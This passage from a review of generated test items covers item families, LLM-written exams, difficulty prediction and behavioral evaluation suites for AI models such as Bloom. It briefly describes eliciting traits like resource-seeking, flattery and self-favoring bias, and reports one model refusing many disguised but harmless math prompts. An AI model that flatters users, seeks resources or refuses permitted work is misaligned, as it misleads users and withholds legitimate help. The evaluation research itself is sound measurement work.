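The team tested whether the features interacted with gender, migration background, home language, parents' occupational status, and the child's confidence, anxiety and interest in mathematics. Radicals did so quite often. They interacted with interest in mathematics in 12 of the 24 number models, and with gender in 11 number models and 12 geometry models. Sonnleitner and colleagues do not regard this as unfair in itself, because carrying and counting are part of what a mathematics test should measure. Context effects are a bigger worry,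 since knowing what is in a picture is not a mathematical skill.

Contexts interacted with group membership less often, in an average of 4.3 number models and 5.4 geometry models per background variable. Some of these interactions are probably due to chance. Sonnleitner and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, so if each model had one or two contextual features to test, chance would produce one or two false positives among 24 models for each variable. The pattern is clearer for migration background, which interacted with context in eight models in each subject. Home language mattered much less, which suggests that some pictures were unfamiliar to children from other cultures whether or not they spoke the language of the school. Replacing text with pictures had removed most of the reading from the test, but the pictures required a different kind of background knowledge.

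The affected contexts shared no theme, so a reviewer could hardly have predicted them. Careful experiments can sometimes identify problematic features in advance. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* describes work by Arendasy and Sommer, who found that some design features of matrix problems made items more likely to function differently for men and women, although those features had little to do with reasoning. They built generators that exclude such features and reported losing at most 1% of items after calibration. Developers in most other projects had to discard 10% to 30%.

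### Why the studies disagree

In these studies, generated siblings were mostly equal in difficulty in university courses but often unequal in primary schools. The subject explains some of this. In a physics problem, the generator mainly changes numbers, and students often solve such problems with a calculator or in symbols, so an awkward number makes little difference. The Luxembourg team deliberately changed the whole setting of a problem, and young children also seem to react more strongly to a new setting than older ones. In the nursing questions, even a new wrong option could change the difficulty considerably, so a small edit to a question's content can matter more than a new picture or number.

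Differences in method explain at least as much. Most of these studies count how many families show a statistically significant difference, and that count depends on the number of answers as well as on how much the siblings differ. The table shows how often a significance test at the 5% level would detect the difference between two siblings with true success rates of 70% and 75%.

| Answers per sibling | Chance of detecting a five-point difference |
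|---|---|
| 92 | 12% |
| 426 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 5,000 | more than 99% |

When two siblings differ slightly, a researcher with 92 answers, as in Bejar and colleagues' field study, would usually report that they are equivalent, but with 5,000 answers would usually report a difference. A large study may find more unequal families than a small one only because it can detect smaller differences.

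An ordinary significance test assumes that siblings are equal unless the data strongly contradict this. An equivalence test starts by assuming that they differ by at least some stated amount, so an analyst needs good data to conclude that they are alike. Chen, West and Zilles (2019), in *Predicting the difficulty of automatic item generators on exams*, used an equivalence test for a related question, whether students do as well on a generator in the exam as on their last practice attempt. Their data covered two introductory courses over several semesters, with 3,784 enrollments and 256,168 submitted answers. In nine of ten classes, they showed that the average success rates in practice and in the exam were within five percentage points of each other. In the tenth, exam results may have been five or more points worse.

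Their result applies to the average over all the generators in a class, so it does not establish that siblings are equal, but the method would suit that question well. Tests for a difference and tests for equivalence can give answers that seem contradictory. If 5,000 people answer each of two siblings and the success rates are 70% and 72.5%, the difference is statistically significant, but the siblings are also equivalent to within five points. If only 100 people answer each and the rates are 70% and 78%, the difference is not significant, but the data do not show equivalence either. An estimate of the within-family spread, with a margin of error, avoids this confusion because more answers make the estimate more precise without making it systematically larger.

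### How often siblings differ, and by how much

Counts of uneven families can still give a rough idea of how common they are. Six of the 16 ACT families had detectable differences, as did a minority of the 300 university generators. In Luxembourg, context changed the difficulty in 25 of the 47 item models in the table above. For mathematics templates written by experienced developers, it therefore seems reasonable to expect between a few percent and about half of families to be detectably uneven, depending on how much the template varies and how many people answer.

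The size of the differences is more useful to a developer, and the smaller trials are still the better source for it. Their spreads were about 0.14 logits for the ACT, probably 0.3 for the GRE, and 0.6 or more for the nursing questions and number series. On a question that half the test-takers get right, a difference of 0.14 logits is about 3 percentage points and 0.6 is about 15.

Whether this matters depends on how many families a score combines. By the flattening formula, with a discrimination of 1 on the GRE's scale, even with a spread of 0.7 logits a test would need to be only about 17% longer to keep the same precision. That is manageable for an exam with 30 or 40 questions, but a result based on one sibling has no other questions to average out the difference.

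## Questions written by language models and answered by people

Most of the families described so far come from templates that list what may vary from one question to the next. A prompt for a language model does not list this, but several teams have given AI-written questions to large numbers of people.

### Reading passages for an English test

Reading comprehension was one of the subjects that had been hard to write templates for. In *The interactive reading task*, Attali, Runge and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write both the passages and the questions. They worked for Duolingo, whose online English test many colleges use in admissions.

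Their prompt contained an instruction to write a certain kind of text, three to five example texts with titles and topics, and a topic for the new text. The topics came from a list of 270 academic subjects and 45 news categories. The team therefore knew each passage's genre and topic, but not how rare its vocabulary was or how plainly it stated its main idea, both of which could easily act as radicals.

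GPT-3 also wrote the wrong answer options. For a question about the best title, the program had it write more passages from the same instructions and topic, then a title for each. The original passage's title was the right answer, and some of the other titles were the wrong options. Questions about the main idea worked the same way.

GPT-3 produced more than 14,000 passages. Automatic filters removed texts that were too long or too short, repeated themselves or contained offensive words. The team drew 800 of the remaining passages and generated a full set of questions for 789. Each then went through at least three reviews for content and two for fairness, which took about 15 minutes per passage in total. The reviewers kept 454 of the 789 passages, or 58%.

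The field trial took place at the end of Duolingo's free practice test, where each person got one passage at random. In 21 days, people completed nearly 200,000 sessions, which gave about 425 responses to each of 5,246 items, counting each blank in a fill-in-the-gaps exercise as an item. The average score was 70%. To measure discrimination, the team correlated scores on each item with scores on the whole practice test. The average correlation was 0.27, and 6% of items fell below 0.1. These results are respectable for a practice test that lasts at most 15 minutes and contains no other reading items. About 3% of the wrong options were chosen by people with higher average scores than those who chose the right answer. Dropping those options would cut the share of items below 0.1 from 6% to 2%.

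These results reflect the reviewers' work as well as GPT-3's, since the reviewers had thrown out 42% of the passages. The items also varied widely in difficulty. Because the program assigned passages at random, the groups were about equally able, so most of that variation must be real. GPT-3 had replaced the item writers, but the team still had to collect answers in a field trial to discover this variation.

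### Exams for 91 college classes

The largest comparison with questions by human experts is Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*. They generated a separate ten-question, multiple-choice exam for each college course, using OpenAI's o3-mini both to write the questions and to judge them:

1. The generator received the course description, syllabus and past homework or exams, along with five good example questions, and wrote one new question.
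2. The judge compared the question with the course material and labeled it good or bad. It rejected one biochemistry question, for example, because it asked about the rules for handing in the final report.
3. The program added the labeled question to the generator's prompt as an example, up to five of each kind, and went back to step 1 until it had 20 good questions.
4. The judge checked the 20 again, removed any that did not suit the course or whose answer it disputed, and ranked the rest by difficulty. The hardest ten became the exam.

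The generator's prompt called for high levels of several features that a template developer would treat as radicals, such as the number of reasoning steps, the closeness of the wrong options to the right one and the unfamiliarity of the setting. Nobody recorded the level of each feature in a given question, however. The prompt also required every question to test a new concept, so the ten questions on an exam were not siblings in the sense used for templates.

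For comparison, Isley and colleagues took 24 questions from a 2012 practice statistics exam for Advanced Placement (AP), an American program that offers college-level courses in high schools. For each statistics class, o3-mini picked ten of the 24 that matched the course, starting with the hardest.

The study ran in the spring semester of 2025. Students took a common pre-test of quantitative reasoning at the start and the exam for their class near the end. Neither they nor their instructors knew who or what had written the questions. Of 182 classes that joined, 121 returned exam data. The team excluded 30 of those because it had made their exams by hand while piloting the procedure. That left 1,208 students in 71 classes with AI-written exams and 478 students in 20 statistics classes with AP questions.

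Isley and colleagues fitted a two-parameter logistic model to all the answers at once, with the pre-test questions as anchor items. The model was hierarchical, like the item cloning model, with each question's difficulty and the logarithm of its discrimination drawn from normal distributions. But these distributions covered all the questions in the study, so their spread does not measure how much the AI-written questions varied among themselves.

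| | AI-written questions | AP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | about 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest information of a ten-question exam | 3.85 | 2.61 |
| Reliability at that point | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The AI-written questions were clearly easier. A student of average ability had about a 64% chance of answering a typical one correctly, compared with 40% for a typical AP question. The evidence that the AI-written questions discriminated better is weak, because the 95% interval for the difference (−0.09 to 0.25) includes zero. The gap in information is larger, but discrimination explains less than half of it. Some AP exams mixed a few very hard questions with easier ones, which spread their information over a wider range of ability.

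Isley and colleagues gave AP questions to every statistics class and to no other class, rather than assigning the exams at random, so nobody can separate the effect of who wrote a question from the effect of the subject. The pre-test puts the two groups on one scale only if their ability changed equally, if at all, over the semester. If students in the other subjects gained 0.3 more on the ability scale than the statistics students, the AI-written questions would look 0.3 easier than they were.

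The AI-written questions also had far fewer answers each, typically about 17 given 1,208 students in 71 classes, or somewhat more where several sections shared an exam. The average AP question had about 200. A success rate based on 17 answers has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and the hierarchical model pulls such uncertain estimates towards the overall average. This may be why none of the AI-written questions had low discrimination, while two of the 24 AP questions did. A few bad questions among the hundreds that o3-mini wrote would be very hard to detect.

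Guessing may also have favored the AI-written questions. Weak students will guess some answers correctly, which flattens a question's curve, and the two-parameter model doesn't account for this. The effect is larger for hard questions, so the model probably understates the discrimination of the AP questions more than that of the AI-written ones.

The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that, after automatic filtering, o3-mini's questions worked about as well on average as retired questions from a standardized test. But the procedure controlled difficulty poorly. The prompt asked for exams on which an average student would score around 50%, and the program kept only the questions that the judge ranked hardest, yet students got about 60% right.

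### How few projects collect answers

Most research on AI-written questions has not reached a field trial. Tan and colleagues found that many of the 60 studies in their review did not report the measurement properties of their items, so they searched the texts for relevant words. Only ten of the 60 mentioned "validity" and eight mentioned "reliability", often to describe how well human annotators agreed with one another. Every use of "fairness" referred to fair comparisons between models.

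Word counts are a crude measure, since a study can report success rates without using any of these terms. The search also ended in August 2023, so the review mostly covers older models such as T5 and BERT. Tan and colleagues suggest that many of the researchers came from language processing and wanted to produce fluent questions rather than measure ability. They also describe a later exception by Sayin and Gierl (2024), who built explicit models of the knowledge and the item structure, used GPT-3.5 to write 12,500 exam items from them, and then ran field trials.

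Isley and colleagues found only two earlier studies in which people answered both AI-written and human-written questions. One had 36 participants and the other 207. In both, the two kinds of questions were similarly difficult, but the AI-written ones discriminated slightly worse in the first study and slightly better in the second. Samples that small could easily produce either difference by chance.

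### Predicting difficulty from the text

Language models can write questions much faster than field trials can test them on people, so researchers have tried to predict a question's difficulty from its wording. Peters, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Based Approaches to Item Difficulty Modeling in Large-Scale Assessments*, reviewed 37 articles, containing 46 studies, that compared such predictions with difficulties measured from people's answers. Half of the studies were about language tests and a third about medical exams.

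The correlation between predicted and measured difficulty ranged from 0.04 to 0.87 and averaged 0.545 across the 17 studies that reported one. In the eight studies that predicted difficulty on the Rasch scale, the typical error (the root mean square error) ranged from 0.35 to 1.30 logits and averaged 0.74. Peters and colleagues warn against comparing individual studies because the studies used different subjects and scales. The averages are only a rough guide for the same reason.

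The correlation of 0.87 came from school tests for kindergarten to grade 5. GPT-4o rated each question on features such as the skill it required and the quality of its wrong options. A conventional statistical model then learned from a bank of calibrated questions how those ratings related to difficulty. Peters and colleagues recommend about 1,000 calibrated questions for training such a model. Established testing programs have that many, but the developer of a new kind of test does not. Expert judgment is not an obvious alternative, since one study in the review's background literature found that its correlation with measured difficulty was as low as 0.38.

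The simplest method is to ask a language model how hard a question is. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* with 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admissions test, which the testing program had already classified as easy, medium or hard. They compared models on 217 of the questions. GPT-4.1 did best, classifying 62% correctly, compared with the 35% it would have scored by labeling every question "easy". Newer and more capable models did much worse.

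| True level | GPT-4.1 correct | GPT-5 correct | GPT-5.4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55% | 100% | 96% |
| Medium | 85% | 11% | 5% |
| Hard | 43% | 0% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 labeled 180 of the 217 questions as easy. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer made its labels less accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that can answer nearly everything gives little indication of what students find hard.

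The labels were not meaningless, though. GPT-5 labeled 36 questions as medium, and 28 of those were hard and none easy. With enough calibrated questions, a developer could learn that "medium" from GPT-5 usually means hard. But that correction would apply only to the model and prompt it came from. Giving GPT-5 nine labeled examples, or telling it to answer as a weak student, improved its labels, whereas examples made GPT-4.1's labels worse. ConvBERT, a far smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained on about 1,000 of the labeled questions, beat all the prompted models on their main measure of agreement, weighted kappa. (Kappa is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement; ConvBERT reached 0.625 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.578.)

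Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should be careful when asking language models for questions of a given difficulty. A generator that underestimates difficulty would be expected to write questions harder than intended. In the college exams the error went the other way, so developers cannot assume that one fixed correction will work for all generators.

### Models as simulated test-takers

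Another approach is to have language models take the test and treat their answers as if they came from people. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tried this with 18 open-weight models of very different sizes. They used 549 questions on reading, history and economics from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of pupils, and 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English.

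For each question, the researchers averaged the probability that a model assigned to each of the four options over four orderings of the options. They treated these averages as the shares of a class that would choose each option. Large models put almost all the probability on one option, but students in a real class rarely agree that much, so the researchers spread the probabilities out until they matched the human answers as closely as possible. They fitted this adjustment to the same data they used for the evaluation, so the results are a best case.

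The models matched people best on the easiest group of Cambridge questions, where the correlation between a model's probability for the right answer and the share of people who got it right ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Correlations were weaker and less consistent on other questions. They were negative for some fourth-grade history questions, meaning that a model tended to give the right answer a higher probability on questions that children found harder. The models resembled one another far more than they resembled people, so a panel of 18 models would largely repeat the same mistakes.

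The models were especially poor at predicting which wrong option would attract people. Säuberli and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that gives the right answer the same probability on every question and splits the rest evenly among the wrong options. Only a few very large models beat that rule, and only on one group of questions. Predicting the appeal of wrong options matters for siblings because, as in the nursing trial, one new wrong option can change a question's difficulty considerably. Säuberli and colleagues advise against using models as pilot participants without further training.

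Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, provided that training, building on earlier work by Maeda. Ormerod had 754,000 answers by sixth-graders to 275 English questions and used them to train models from the Qwen3 family:

1. He divided the ability scale into 20 bands and gave each a verbal label, from "Critical" at the bottom to "Exemplary" at the top.
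2. For each question, he estimated how often pupils in each band chose each option.
3. He trained a model to reproduce those percentages when its prompt contained the question and the label.
4. For a question that the model had not seen, he read off the probability of the right answer at all 20 levels. Together these form a simulated version of the item's curve, from which he estimated its difficulty and discrimination.

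The best model's estimates correlated with the real values at 0.503 for difficulty and 0.446 for discrimination. A smaller language model trained directly on the text reached only 0.239 and 0.061. The discrimination result is more notable because discrimination is normally hard to predict from text.

Ormerod also tried the method on 667 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam, which many teams had used in a 2024 competition. The best correlation was 0.381, with a typical error of 0.288 on the competition's scale. Predicting the average difficulty for every question gives an error of 0.31, so the model explained only about 14% of the variation in difficulty, but it still did better than most earlier attempts. Ormerod considers the method useful for screening questions in low-stakes tests but not yet reliable enough to replace trials with people.

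### What the predictions are good for

Predicting difficulty with a correlation of r leaves an error of √(1 − r²) times the original spread in difficulty. The table shows this error for the results above and, for comparison, for the engineered puzzles whose difficulty developers predict from radicals.

| Method | Correlation with measured difficulty | Remaining error, as a share of the spread |
|---|---|---|
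| Radicals of engineered puzzles | 0.89 to 0.96 | 28% to 46% |
| Text, best study in the review by Peters and colleagues | 0.87 | 49% |
| Text, average of that review | 0.545 | 84% |
| Trained simulated pupils, English (Ormerod) | 0.50 | 86% |
| Trained simulated candidates, medicine (Ormerod) | 0.38 | 92% |
| Untrained models, best group of questions (Säuberli and colleagues) | 0.32 to 0.56 | 83% to 95% |

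A prediction can also be judged by how many real answers would be equally informative. On the Rasch scale, the variance of a difficulty estimate is roughly 1 / (0.2 × n), where n is the number of answers and 0.2 is about right for a question that 70% of people get right. Setting this equal to the square of the average error, 0.74 logits, gives n ≈ 9. The average text-based prediction is therefore about as informative as nine people's answers, and the best in the review, with an error of 0.35, is about as informative as 40. Harris's minimum for calibrating a question with the simplest model was 200. An analyst can therefore shorten a field trial a little by using a prediction as a starting estimate and correcting it with the answers.

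Using the difficulty of a calibrated item from the same family is often more accurate than a typical text-based estimate, since the within-family spread of the ACT and GRE templates was well below 0.74 logits. For the nursing variants and number series, it would have been no more accurate.

For a low-stakes test with many questions, errors of 0.74 logits could be acceptable if they were independent. By the flattening formula, such a test would need to be about 19% longer when discrimination is 1 on the logit scale. But errors in the same direction would not average out. A test that used GPT-5.4's labels would treat most of its hard questions as easy, and students who failed them would get scores that were too low.

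Models are more useful for deciding which questions to field-test. *Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) used 52,759 mathematics and English questions from US state tests, 34% of which the testing program had permanently rejected. A small language model wrote a two-sentence critique of each question, and a classifier was trained to predict rejection from the question and critique together. The small model did no better than chance when asked directly to accept or reject each question, so the classifier's skill came from training on the program's past decisions.

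With its normal threshold, the classifier caught 64% of the rejected questions and passed 81% of the acceptable ones. With a stricter threshold, it caught 90% but passed only 42%. If a generator wrote 1,000 questions and 340 were bad, the stricter threshold would send 311 to the field trial, including 34 bad ones, cutting the share of bad questions from 34% to 11%. It would also discard 383 good questions, which would be wasteful if people had written them but matters little if a language model can write more for almost nothing.

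The classifier was much better at mathematics than at English, possibly because Maeda and Lu left out the reading passages. It caught only 27% of the questions that developers had rejected over bias, fairness or accessibility, so people still have to look for those problems.

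## Sibling scenarios given to AI models

A developer who tests AI models can collect hundreds of answers to a new question within an hour, while an exam board may wait months. Even so, the first large project in which language models wrote tests for other models checked only the content of the questions. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to generate 154 test sets. They made the simplest sets by asking a model to write yes-or-no questions about a trait, such as wanting to acquire resources, and the most complex through several rounds of generation and filtering. Crowd workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, which mark the answer that counts as showing the trait.

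Reviewers of exam templates check similar things. Perez and colleagues did not calibrate the questions' difficulty, so a question that nearly every model answers the same way counted as much as one that separates models sharply.

### How Bloom builds a suite

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, automates more of the work. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a process that starts from a seed, a configuration file that describes the behavior, names the models to use and can include example transcripts. Four stages follow:

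1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and the examples and writes an account of the behavior and how it comes about.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios. Each specifies the situation, the simulated user, the tested model's standing instructions and an example of how the behavior might appear.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and any software tools that the tested model calls. It adapts to the replies, and stops when it has elicited the behavior or reached the maximum number of turns.
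4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior. Rollouts that score 7 or more count towards the elicitation rate.

Because the simulated user adapts, two AI models that start from the same scenario soon face different conversations. An exam board would treat these as sibling items rather than the same item. Testers who need identical wording can set up fixed single-turn tests instead.

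Bloom's diversity setting controls how many scenarios share a common base. At 0.2, a suite of 50 starts with ten base scenarios, and the ideation model perturbs each of them four times, which makes ten item families of five siblings each. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom cannot guarantee that two test cases will differ by exactly one word.

A suite of sibling scenarios contains less information than its size suggests. If siblings' scores correlate at 0.5 (an assumed figure), 50 rollouts in families of five estimate the average about as precisely as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 17, unrelated scenarios.

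### What Bloom's checks cover

Gupta and colleagues wrote instructions that gave a model one of ten quirks, such as flattering the user or growing steadily more cheerful. They ran 50 rollouts on each quirky model and 50 on the same model without the instructions. The judge did not see the instructions. The elicitation rates separated the quirky model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the quirky one.

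This is good evidence that the suites respond to large differences in behavior, but weak evidence that sibling scenarios are equivalent. A rate based on 50 independent rollouts has a standard error of at most about seven percentage points, so a gap of 30 points between two models will usually stand out even if the scenarios are very unequal.

The team also hand-labeled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors and compared the labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of .86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with .75. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around .86 runs from roughly .75 to .92. Opus agreed with the human labels most consistently at the two ends of the scale, so it is least dependable for scenarios in the middle, which also vary most.

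### Sibling differences and rerun noise

To see how stable the scores were, Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. In a second experiment, they used ten base scenarios with five variants each. In both experiments, the standard deviation of each group of five scores was highest when the group's average was middling and low when the average was very low or very high.

The limits of the scale account for part of this shape. Five scores can average 1 only if all of them are 1. In general, scores between 1 and 10 with an average of m cannot have a standard deviation above

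√((m − 1)(10 − m))

which is 4.5 for an average of 5.5, 2.8 for an average of 2 and zero for an average of 1. The scale does not force the peak in the middle, since five scores of 5 would have no spread at all. The peak therefore does carry information: a middling average usually comes from a mixture of high and low scores, and not from a behavior that is half present every time.

Item response theory predicts a similar pattern for siblings. If difficulty within a family has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, a sibling one standard deviation from the average has an elicitation rate about 12 points higher or lower when the family's average rate is 50%, but only about two points when it is 5%. A family that looks uniform because its average rate is close to zero may have the same spread in difficulty as one that looks erratic.

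Neither plot shows whether variants of a scenario differ by more than reruns of a single scenario do. Gupta and colleagues seem to have run each variant once, in which case two sources of variation add up:

variance among variants = variance among siblings + variance among reruns

Suppose that scores on middling scenarios have a standard deviation of 2.0 across reruns and 2.5 across variants. The differences between siblings then have a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 2.0²) = 1.5 points on the ten-point scale. If the variants' standard deviation were also 2.0, there would be no detectable difference between siblings. The post describes the shape of the two patterns but does not subtract one variance from the other, so it does not separate sibling differences from rerun noise.

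Other teams have separated the variance between reruns from the variance between scenarios. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, ran 213 scenarios five times on each of four model configurations and judged each run three times. Reruns of the same scenario accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance in judge-assigned scores, and differences between scenarios accounted for between almost none and 31%. Those scenarios were not siblings, but the same analysis would work on Bloom's families.

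An easier control is to send the same prompt twice. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to logic problems presented in equivalent ways, with the unchanged prompt as a baseline. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored between 93 and 96 on that baseline. Without it, a reader would have attributed the missing 4 to 7 points to the rewording.

### When a different model writes the scenarios

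A suite's results may be stable with one generator but change with another. Gupta and colleagues report mostly small differences between three suites generated from the same seed, but they also changed the models inside the pipeline.

In one experiment, four models each wrote 100 single-turn questions to test for political bias. Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a Democratic slant than the others, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. Claude and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Letting the question-writing model search the web also made the questions more neutral.

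In another experiment, four models each played the user in the same set of scenarios. For the quirk of growing more cheerful, the scores of the quirky model and the ordinary one differed by about six points on the ten-point scale with most of the simulated users, but by one point when GPT-5 played the user.

Rankings were more stable than absolute rates, though not always. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how strongly each model favored options associated with itself, and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples in the seed, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, while the order of the other three shifted.

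### Templates from a school mathematics test

Capability tests offer firmer evidence about siblings because the answers can be scored without a judge. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates. One asks how long someone needs to peel and fry a given amount of food, with slots for the name, the food, the speeds and the total. Conditions on the numbers, such as divisibility, keep the answer a whole number. The team generated 50 siblings per template and arranged the 5,000 questions into 50 sets, each with one sibling from every template.

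GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on the sets and on a version that adds an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. The right answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones.

| Model | 100 original questions | Siblings, average of 50 sets | Standard deviation across sets | Siblings with an irrelevant remark |
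|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 2.9 | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned | 74% | 74.6% | 2.9 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues stress that Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Those gaps are less surprising given that the highest and lowest of 50 random draws typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 13.5 points for Gemma2-9B. If the questions in each set had been unrelated to those in every other set, the standard deviation at 79% correct would have been 4.1 points, larger than the 3.0 the team found for Gemma2-9B.

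Squaring the ratio of 3.0 to 4.1 gives 0.54, so about half of the variation in whether Gemma2-9B solves a question lies among siblings, and the other half lies between templates. The team had the model pick its most likely next word at every step, so rerunning a question would have given nearly the same answer, and rerun noise cannot explain the variation among siblings. For a pupil who had either mastered a type of problem or not, the share among siblings would be close to zero. That share is also about half for Phi-3-mini and Llama3-8B, and nearer three quarters for GPT-4o, which made few mistakes of any kind.

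Most models scored close to their result on the original questions when only names, foods and places changed, but changing only the numbers lowered the average score and increased the variation.

### Were the siblings harder than their parents?

On the original questions, 21 of the 25 models scored above the center of their sibling scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination, meaning that the original questions were in the training data. A published parent item may be unusually easy for an AI model that has seen it before, a problem with no close counterpart in the exam trials.

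However, the evidence for a general drop is weak. If the original questions are treated as a fifty-first set drawn from the same templates, Gemma2-9B's drop of about eight points is 2.6 standard deviations, but Phi-3-mini's is 1.5 and GPT-4o's is zero. The drops in 21 of the 25 models are also not independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the average sibling, nearly all the models would have dropped together.

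That appears to be part of what happened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again and fitted a separate model of this form to each:

logit(P) = u_j + βV + γN

Here u_j is the easiness of template j, V is 1 for a sibling and 0 for an original question, and N is the question's number load, the sum of the base-ten logarithms of its whole numbers. A question containing 44 and 58 has a load of 3.4, and one containing 440 and 580 has a load of 5.4.

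When the analysis left out number load, β differed significantly from zero in eight of the 20 models. The siblings also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range hardly changed. Accounting for number load removed the significant drop in four of the eight models. When Długosz and colleagues had the models write a short program to do the arithmetic, number load no longer had a significant effect. For language models of that size, the magnitude of a number was therefore a radical that the template's designers had treated as an incidental.

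The other twelve models may still have dropped a little, since 100 original questions are often too few to detect a real difference of three or four points. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

A random sample of siblings can also miss the hardest ones. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched each template for siblings that a given model would fail. Their method collects the model's correct solutions to other siblings, and rates a new sibling as harder the further the model's internal activity is from its activity on those solutions. It then changes one slot at a time and keeps the versions rated hardest.

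Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 9.7% lower on random siblings than on the original questions, and 17.6% lower on siblings the search explored. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B lost 2.2% and 9.0%. Llama-3.1-70B lost only 2.3% on the siblings the search explored, but solved just 42% of the hardest 5% of siblings. The normal distribution of difficulty that the item cloning model assumes may therefore describe such families poorly. An average over random siblings also gives little information about a rare one that nearly always causes a failure.

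### Rewording, clutter and newer models

Human test-takers should notice rewording less than any other change to a question, provided the meaning stays the same. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with seven billion parameters scored six to ten percentage points lower on paraphrased science questions than on the originals. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that only a minority of models chose the same option every time when given multiple-choice questions and five paraphrases of each.

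Contamination cannot be the whole reason, because it would always favor the original wording, and in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) models often failed the original question and then solved a paraphrase. Large models still show the effect. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) averaged scores over several wordings of each answer option, which shrank the gap between English and Spanish from 4.4 to 1.9 points for a model with 72 billion parameters and from 4.0 to 2.7 for one with 120 billion. Translation itself can change which questions are harder than others. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted item response models to a multiple-choice knowledge test and found that 21% of items shifted in difficulty between English and Spanish and 69% between English and Swahili.

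Irrelevant information caused the largest losses in 2024 but has become much less of a problem for strong models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when given irrelevant context, and the stronger models largely coped with new wording and formatting. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open-weight models tolerated 32 irrelevant rules in a logic problem. Two reasoning models made no mistakes with 128 irrelevant rules, but another, DeepSeek-R1 14B, fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

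*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on the GSM-Symbolic siblings. It does not give the model's score on the original questions, but the drop can be at most 3.2 points, since no score can exceed 100%. The paper's other results are harder to believe. Gemini 3 scored 26.4% with minimal reasoning, far below GPT-4o's score in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on a harder version (85.5%) than on the standard one (75.7%). The most likely cause is the way the scoring program read the answers.

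In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised competition mathematics problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling words backwards or interleaving two problems, and told the models how to undo each one. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the disguised prompts. Such refusals count as wrong answers in a mathematics test, but in a behavioral suite that measures refusals, the formatting would have changed the behavior being measured.

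### Wording in tests of behavior

The progress on mathematics may not carry over to behavior. Better models converge on the right answer to a word problem, and when nearly every answer is right, scores on siblings can differ only slightly. A question about what a model would do in some situation often has no single right answer.

Rewording can change how models rank even on a harmless open-ended prompt. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe an alien creature and scores how far it departs from life on Earth. It compares six wordings that differ in details such as "imagine" or "picture" and "creature" or "organism". Across pairs of wordings, the rank correlation between the models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model wrote only ten descriptions per new wording, so some of this disagreement is random variation between runs.

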